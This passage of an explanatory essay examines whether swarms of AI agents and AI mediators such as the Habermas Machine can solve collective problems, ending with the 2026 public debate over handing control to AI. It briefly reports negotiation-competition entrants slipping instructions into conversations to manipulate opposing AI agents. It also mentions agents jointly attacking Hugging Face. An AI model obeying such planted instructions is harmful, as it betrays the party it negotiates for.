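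A theoretical paper promises much larger gains. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare one model that learns everything with a system that sends each question to one of K specialists. They measure a problem's difficulty by its number of dimensions, roughly how many separate features a learner must take into account. With N training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are:

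- one model: N^(−1/D)
- specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

D is the number of dimensions of all the tasks together, and d is the number for the hardest single task. Suppose D is 20, d is 5 and there are ten specialists. With a million examples, the single model's error is 0.50 and the specialists' is 0.63, so dividing the work doesn't help yet. With a billion examples, the single model's error is 0.35 and the specialists' is 0.16, and the specialists' lead keeps growing with more examples.

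But Liao and colleagues assume that the system sends every question to the right specialist, and that the single model doesn't use the differences between its tasks. Large networks can learn to separate their tasks internally, and the mixture-of-experts design already does something similar. The derivation is therefore a better argument for specialisation than for separate agents. In the finance test, the gain came from dividing the reading among copies of one model, so it didn't require specialised training.

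### Agreeing on the right answer

Once agents have divided the work, they still have to agree on a result. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied whether groups of language models could settle on an arbitrary choice by reacting to each other's opinions. The agents followed the majority less as the groups grew, and beyond a certain size they practically never agreed. That size rose exponentially with the models' skill at language, and for the best models of the time it exceeded the usual size of informal human groups. However, an arbitrary choice has no wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents can agree on a correct one.

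*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the second question with a version of a classic experiment on human groups. Four agents had to make a decision together. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. To succeed, those agents had to argue firmly for it, and the others had to believe them against the apparent consensus. Most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

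So the models could reason well enough to find the answer, but the group lost it in discussion. This is the same failure as the climate committee that never hears about the farmer's wells. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, did much better and chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. This suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem without a new kind of system, though Azhar and Warren say they don't know why it did so well. They had earlier found a related loss when they blended the answers of several models. Only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

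Putting together a very large number of agents doesn't help by itself. The *Superminds Test* examined MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with reportedly two million members. Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* reports that the network did not outperform a single leading model at complex reasoning. But a social network has no coordinator, division of labour or common task, so the study tested a crowd more than an organised team.

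### Ten thousand agents and 950 agents

The best-known organised swarm of AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time, and there was a million-dollar prize for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown is possible. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

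If all the agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Nobody could have waited that long, so the swarm made a practical difference even if it added only speed. The problem also suited a swarm unusually well, because Lean can reject a wrong proof with little compute. However, OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a single agent or a swarm of 100. Without one, it's impossible to say how many of the 10,000 agents contributed anything useful.

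From the first day, journalists including Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, covered a dispute over how much the swarm found by itself. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had exploited leaked details of their research. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its programming assistant. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect what we can conclude about swarms, because 10,000 agents that start from a promising human idea face a much easier search than 10,000 that start from nothing.

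In Anthropic's largest published case, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). The enzyme system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search amounts to a little over two years of work by one agent, and it divides easily because each agent can search a different part of the data.

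Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026). As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. The agents found it in less than a day, but working out its function takes laboratory experiments, which extra agents can't speed up nearly as much.

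### Speed or ability?

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mainly add speed. They can solve many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He calls these among the strongest diminishing returns he has examined. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at dividing such problems among themselves. He also doubts that AI research will accelerate itself fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

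Naam compares the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. The assumed gains are far above the measured ones at 100 agents and larger by orders of magnitude at a billion. His graph extending to a billion agents counts each curve's gain from one to ten agents as one unit, so it compares the curves' shapes, not their starting heights. Extending any measured curve to a billion agents is also a very long extrapolation, and Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like. He names results that would change his mind, including possible findings from data newly released by Anthropic.

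Toby Ord reached a more favourable estimate a few weeks earlier in an essay called *Swarm Scaling*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes its main results. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used half as many, and since they worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, Ord estimates that having ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. The value of n agents is then:

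V = n^λ

where λ lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use a similar number, called the "stepping on toes" parameter, for human researchers who get in each other's way.

If the same rate held for much larger swarms, 10,000 agents would match one agent with 81 to 625 times as many tokens. The 100 years of work on Navier–Stokes would then have achieved what one agent could do in ten months to six years, if it could keep making progress for that long. A million agents would match one agent with about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. Counting a million copies as a million workers, as in the argument from copies, would therefore overstate their output at least 60-fold.

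Ord and Naam disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Ord measures how well agents substitute for tokens and Naam measures how much ability they add. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens raises a model's score on some test by ten points. On Ord's figures, each tenfold increase in agents would then add only five to seven points. Going from 100,000 agents to a million would help only as much as going from one to ten, but would require adding 100,000 times as many agents. Returns would therefore diminish steeply even without the saturation that Naam suspects. Ord had hoped that λ would be lower, because a low value would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

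The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's article on his blog, finds the argument persuasive but isn't sure how much it matters while models keep improving steadily. If a better model raises the chance of success per try from one in a million to one in 100, then 100 copies of it are about as likely to succeed as a million copies of the old one. Diminishing returns from adding copies are therefore a problem for anyone who expects to stop improving models and just run more of them, but much less of a problem for scaling in general.

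Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks agents that learn to coordinate could bring greater returns than Ord's figures imply. He cites an attack on the website Hugging Face in which agents achieved more together than they would have separately. But this is only one case, and breaking into a network is a task where many tries help and success is easy to recognise.

### Can agents learn to organise themselves?

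All these measurements depend on how people have organised the agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), researchers had groups of agents build web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose again, while the group's total kept rising. Dividing the work differently would probably change the group size at which each agent uses the fewest tokens.

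In August 2025, Anthropic's research system relied on detailed instructions that fixed each agent's role and how many agents to start. Epoch AI predicted that month that developers would stop designing these arrangements by hand and instead train models to make such choices, through trial and error with plenty of compute. A year later, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Dot and the Swarm* that this had largely happened. Mollick, who teaches management, had thought that organising agents would require careful design, much like building a company. He now describes it as one more thing AI can learn, and as another example of the bitter lesson.

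If they are right, groups of agents will improve through the same kind of training that has improved single models, and developers won't need a separate theory of collective intelligence first. Better organisation can't make a sequential task divisible, but it can stop a team from trying to divide it. The teams that failed at Minecraft would have done about as well as a single agent if they had given the whole job to one member.

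Large numbers of automated researchers may matter only if the methods for organising them improve fast enough. Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining work "parallelization technology", and proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. Suppose a laboratory can organise 1,000 agents today and 10,000 next year. If it has a million agents by then, the other 990,000 will mostly duplicate work.

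Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If the technology for working together improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, coordination doesn't slow progress. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps up with ordinary growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Standard models of automated research leave this factor out because they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

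Hardly anyone has measured the factor, but Trammell describes an experiment that could. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster. They would record the group size at which added agents start to repeat others' work, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows over a long project as the easy improvements run out, which can look like a failure to work together.

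## Can AI settle disagreements that people cannot?

Copies of one AI model that work for the same owner can disagree only about how to reach a goal. People and governments also disagree about the goal itself, or about who should pay for it. To settle such a dispute, an AI system would need a plan that would work and that the parties would accept and stick to.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, argues that problems such as climate change seem intractable partly because many parties would have to stop acting in their own short-term interest. It adds that a solution must be effective, affordable, timely and morally acceptable to everyone. The last requirement is too strict, since most laws pass even though somebody objects. But the chapter is right that a clever solution can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality.

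A useful test is to imagine that everyone in a dispute knows all the facts and understands everyone else. A town's argument about whether its water is safe would then end, but an argument about who should pay for a new treatment plant would go on.

### Disputes with a right answer

AI has already changed people's minds about facts. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported an experiment in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered each person's reasons with specific evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, but most participants still leaned towards the theory afterwards. A model that argues this well could presumably also talk people into a false belief, so whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate depends a lot on who instructs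 it.

Louis Rosenberg also used questions with right answers to test his system of small chat groups linked by AI agents. In one test, about 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. The typical individual was off by 55 per cent and the average of their separate guesses was off by 25 per cent, but the answer they reached through the system was off by 12 per cent. In another, groups of about 35 people took an IQ test made up of visual patterns. They got 80.5 per cent right, compared with 45.6 per cent for people who took it alone.

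One jar is a very small sample, and some of the gain on the IQ test would have come without any conversation. If 46 per cent of people choose the right pattern out of eight, that pattern will usually win a simple vote, because the wrong votes are spread over the other seven. Rosenberg, who founded the company that sells the system, ran these tests with his colleagues, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

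### The Habermas Machine

Political disputes usually involve values as well as facts. The best-known attempt to mediate them with AI is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works in six steps:

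1. About five people each spend five minutes writing down their opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second language model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.
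5. The members rank the drafts they receive and criticise the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised drafts, and the members vote again.

The voting rule has to keep similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members want the same compromise but each prefers a different wording. If only first choices counted, each wording would get one vote, and a statement that the other two members ranked first would win. The machine uses a ranked-choice rule that prevents this.

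Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Members also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for their greater length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a good diplomat.

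Groups were also less divided after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rises by 40 when one member of a group of five joins the majority, so the average gain of about eight points is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. People who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't move closer together. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from the AI in particular.

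The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Members' own views, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After discussion, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. No policy depended on the statements, so participants gave up nothing by endorsing them. People in a coal-mining town might be harder to persuade if a policy would eliminate their jobs.

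The assembly repeated the earlier results, but the same team ran it, and no independent replication appears to exist. An earlier trial suggests that better discussion needn't bring people closer on policy. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political conversation an AI assistant that suggested changes to their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy under discussion.

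Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly object to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas himself never said discussion should be built around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement that records their disagreement fairly. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the achievement smaller, since two governments can agree on what divides them and still not sign a treaty. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate, whereas participants in the experiments never spoke to each other.

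### From five people to a thousand

If 1,000 people each wrote 65 words, the average in the 2024 study, one person would need four or five hours to read everything, while a language model can do it almost instantly. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a statement written for so many people might be bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions in it.

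The researchers suggest dividing the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. But if ten people who share an unusual objection sit at ten different tables, each table might drop it as one person's complaint, although the ten would have been hard to ignore together. The researchers haven't yet tested the arrangement on a real crowd.

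Participants' time also limits AI mediation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator works faster than a human one but doesn't make taking part any quicker, because people still have to read, write and come back as the debate develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save a lot of time, but people might feel less bound by an agreement their AI representatives reached without them.

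### Finding better bargains

AI may be more useful where the parties can trade concessions. For example, a coal exporter and a low-lying island might negotiate about when mines must close and how much money goes into sea walls. The exporter gets up to 10 points from the closing date and 4 from the sea-wall money, while the island gets up to 4 from the date and 10 from the money. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 7 points. If the exporter gets its way on the date and the island on the money, each gets 10. With more issues, the possible packages soon become too numerous for a committee to compare, but a computer can search them.

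Several companies and universities have tried AI in negotiations. In an early trial by Walmart, about two-thirds of the suppliers that negotiated with a chatbot reached a deal. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at taking a larger share of the deal. Some entrants tried to manipulate the opposing agent by slipping instructions into the conversation, and a hostile government could try the same.

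*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) is more cautious. Its system prepares a summary for a human mediator to review before the two sides meet. The paper doesn't propose replacing the mediator, and it warns that a summary might misrepresent what one side wants.

None of this needed a new architecture or learning method. The table lists the AI behind four of the trials.

| Trial | AI involved | What improved | What didn't change or wasn't tested |
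|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-3 with instructions | The quality of the conversation | Policy positions |
| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo with instructions | Factual beliefs | Disputes about values |
| Tessler and colleagues | Two further-trained versions of Chinchilla | Agreement within groups | Views on Brexit |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Language models that link chat groups | Estimates and puzzle scores | Conflicts of interest |

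The Habermas Machine is the most specialised of these systems, but it is built on Chinchilla, an ordinary transformer. After its designers trained Chinchilla further on people's rankings, it predicted such rankings better than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only instructions. The designers add that developers could also build such a machine from ordinary chatbots. These trials therefore count against the claim that collective problems require a different kind of AI, at least for the kinds of disagreement they covered.

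### What greater intelligence cannot remove

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every set of rankings, and this limit applies to a superintelligence too. The Habermas Machine's voting rule gives up one of the conditions, so a new draft can change which of two older drafts ranks higher, even if nobody has changed their mind about those two. An AI can still help by finding an option that everyone prefers to the existing ones. If it can't find one, somebody has to choose a voting rule, and that choice may decide which option wins.

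A system could avoid the theorem by using the strength of people's preferences instead of just their order. Tessler and colleagues note that it would then have to assume that how strongly different people feel can be compared, and people could gain influence by exaggerating.

Exaggeration can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose that only the owner of a coal mine knows the lowest price worth accepting for it, and only the government knows the most it would pay to close the mine. The owner has a reason to ask for too much and the government to offer too little, so they may fail to agree. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if the possible valuations overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal of this kind unless an outsider adds money. A cleverer mediator can't invent a procedure that avoids this limit, although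 it might learn the true values from other evidence.

Free-riding is a separate difficulty. In the earlier treaty among 100 countries, a country gains 1.5 by leaving the work to others. A better-written treaty doesn't change that if it has no penalty. Monitoring can help if there is one. A country that weighs only its expected gains will keep its promise when:

q × F > g

Here q is the chance that others catch a cheat, F is the penalty and g is the gain from cheating, 1.5 in this case. If inspectors catch 30 per cent of cheats, the penalty must be more than 5. If an AI that analyses satellite pictures and trade records catches 90 per cent, a penalty of 1.7 is enough. Governments may find the smaller penalty easier to agree on and carry out. But if F is zero, even perfect monitoring only lets everybody see who is cheating.

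Intelligence could help most by changing the problem. If AI researchers made cutting emissions so cheap that each country gained by acting alone, a climate treaty would become unnecessary. This is a strong reply to people who think greater intelligence is irrelevant to politics. But this approach doesn't help in disputes about values, such as abortion, where no invention would give both sides what they want.

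### Decisions that people had no part in

People may also reject a good decision because somebody else made it. The economist Benjamin Olken studied this in 49 Indonesian villages, which chose local development projects either at a meeting or by a direct vote of all villagers. The two methods led to similar projects, but people in the villages that voted were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute. If the same holds for decisions by AI, a superintelligent planner could choose the policy voters would have chosen and still get less cooperation.

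Whether people will accept AI even as a mediator is uncertain. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to take part in AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They responded to the idea without being shown any results. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements and often preferred them anyway, but they had already agreed to take part.

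Participation can take a long time. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and other members of the public helped to remake the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula weighs ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. AI could have summarised opinions and calculated the effects of each proposal much sooner. The people affected would still have had to decide whether an older patient should wait longer than a younger one.

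Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants to apply the same principle to AI itself. She proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for people than a company does, but a government could ignore it, which is the enforcement problem described above.

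### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI leaders began to argue in public about whether people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over running governments and companies. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said in a lecture, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He thinks that people accept this future because it seems inevitable, and that they have overestimated how fast AI will displace them.

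*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 25 November, linked that view to Anthropic. According to Mills's sources, some employees there agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

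Rivals took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", arguing that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting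 on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report.

The two sides' stated positions are close. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. Both companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. They compete for customers and public approval, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so neither side is disinterested.

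Outside observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his previous remarks on the topic, though Castro reports that he did point to earlier essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight.

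Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car but not for the kidney formula. A computer that applies the formula completes a task, but it also decides which patient gets an organ. People remain in charge because they chose the formula's ten factors and can change them. If an AI also chose the factors, and chose them better than any panel of doctors and patients, the two sides would have to say whether that still counts as completing a task.

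Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave "little room for human self-determination". She describes an employee of a large laboratory who didn't want an AI to rule humanity but could see no other outcome once superintelligence exists. A person can believe in scaling without drawing that conclusion. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts the scaling laws and the bitter lesson, and expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, but denies that we must accept "AI dictators, benevolent or otherwise".

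Keeping people in charge may itself become a coordination problem. Suppose every company would rather have human managers, but a company that lets AI make all its decisions can undercut the rest. Each company then has a reason to hand control to AI despite this preference. Ball concedes that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, society may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles. The only better alternative to a handover that Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligence. That would also require an agreement that each laboratory and government could gain by breaking.
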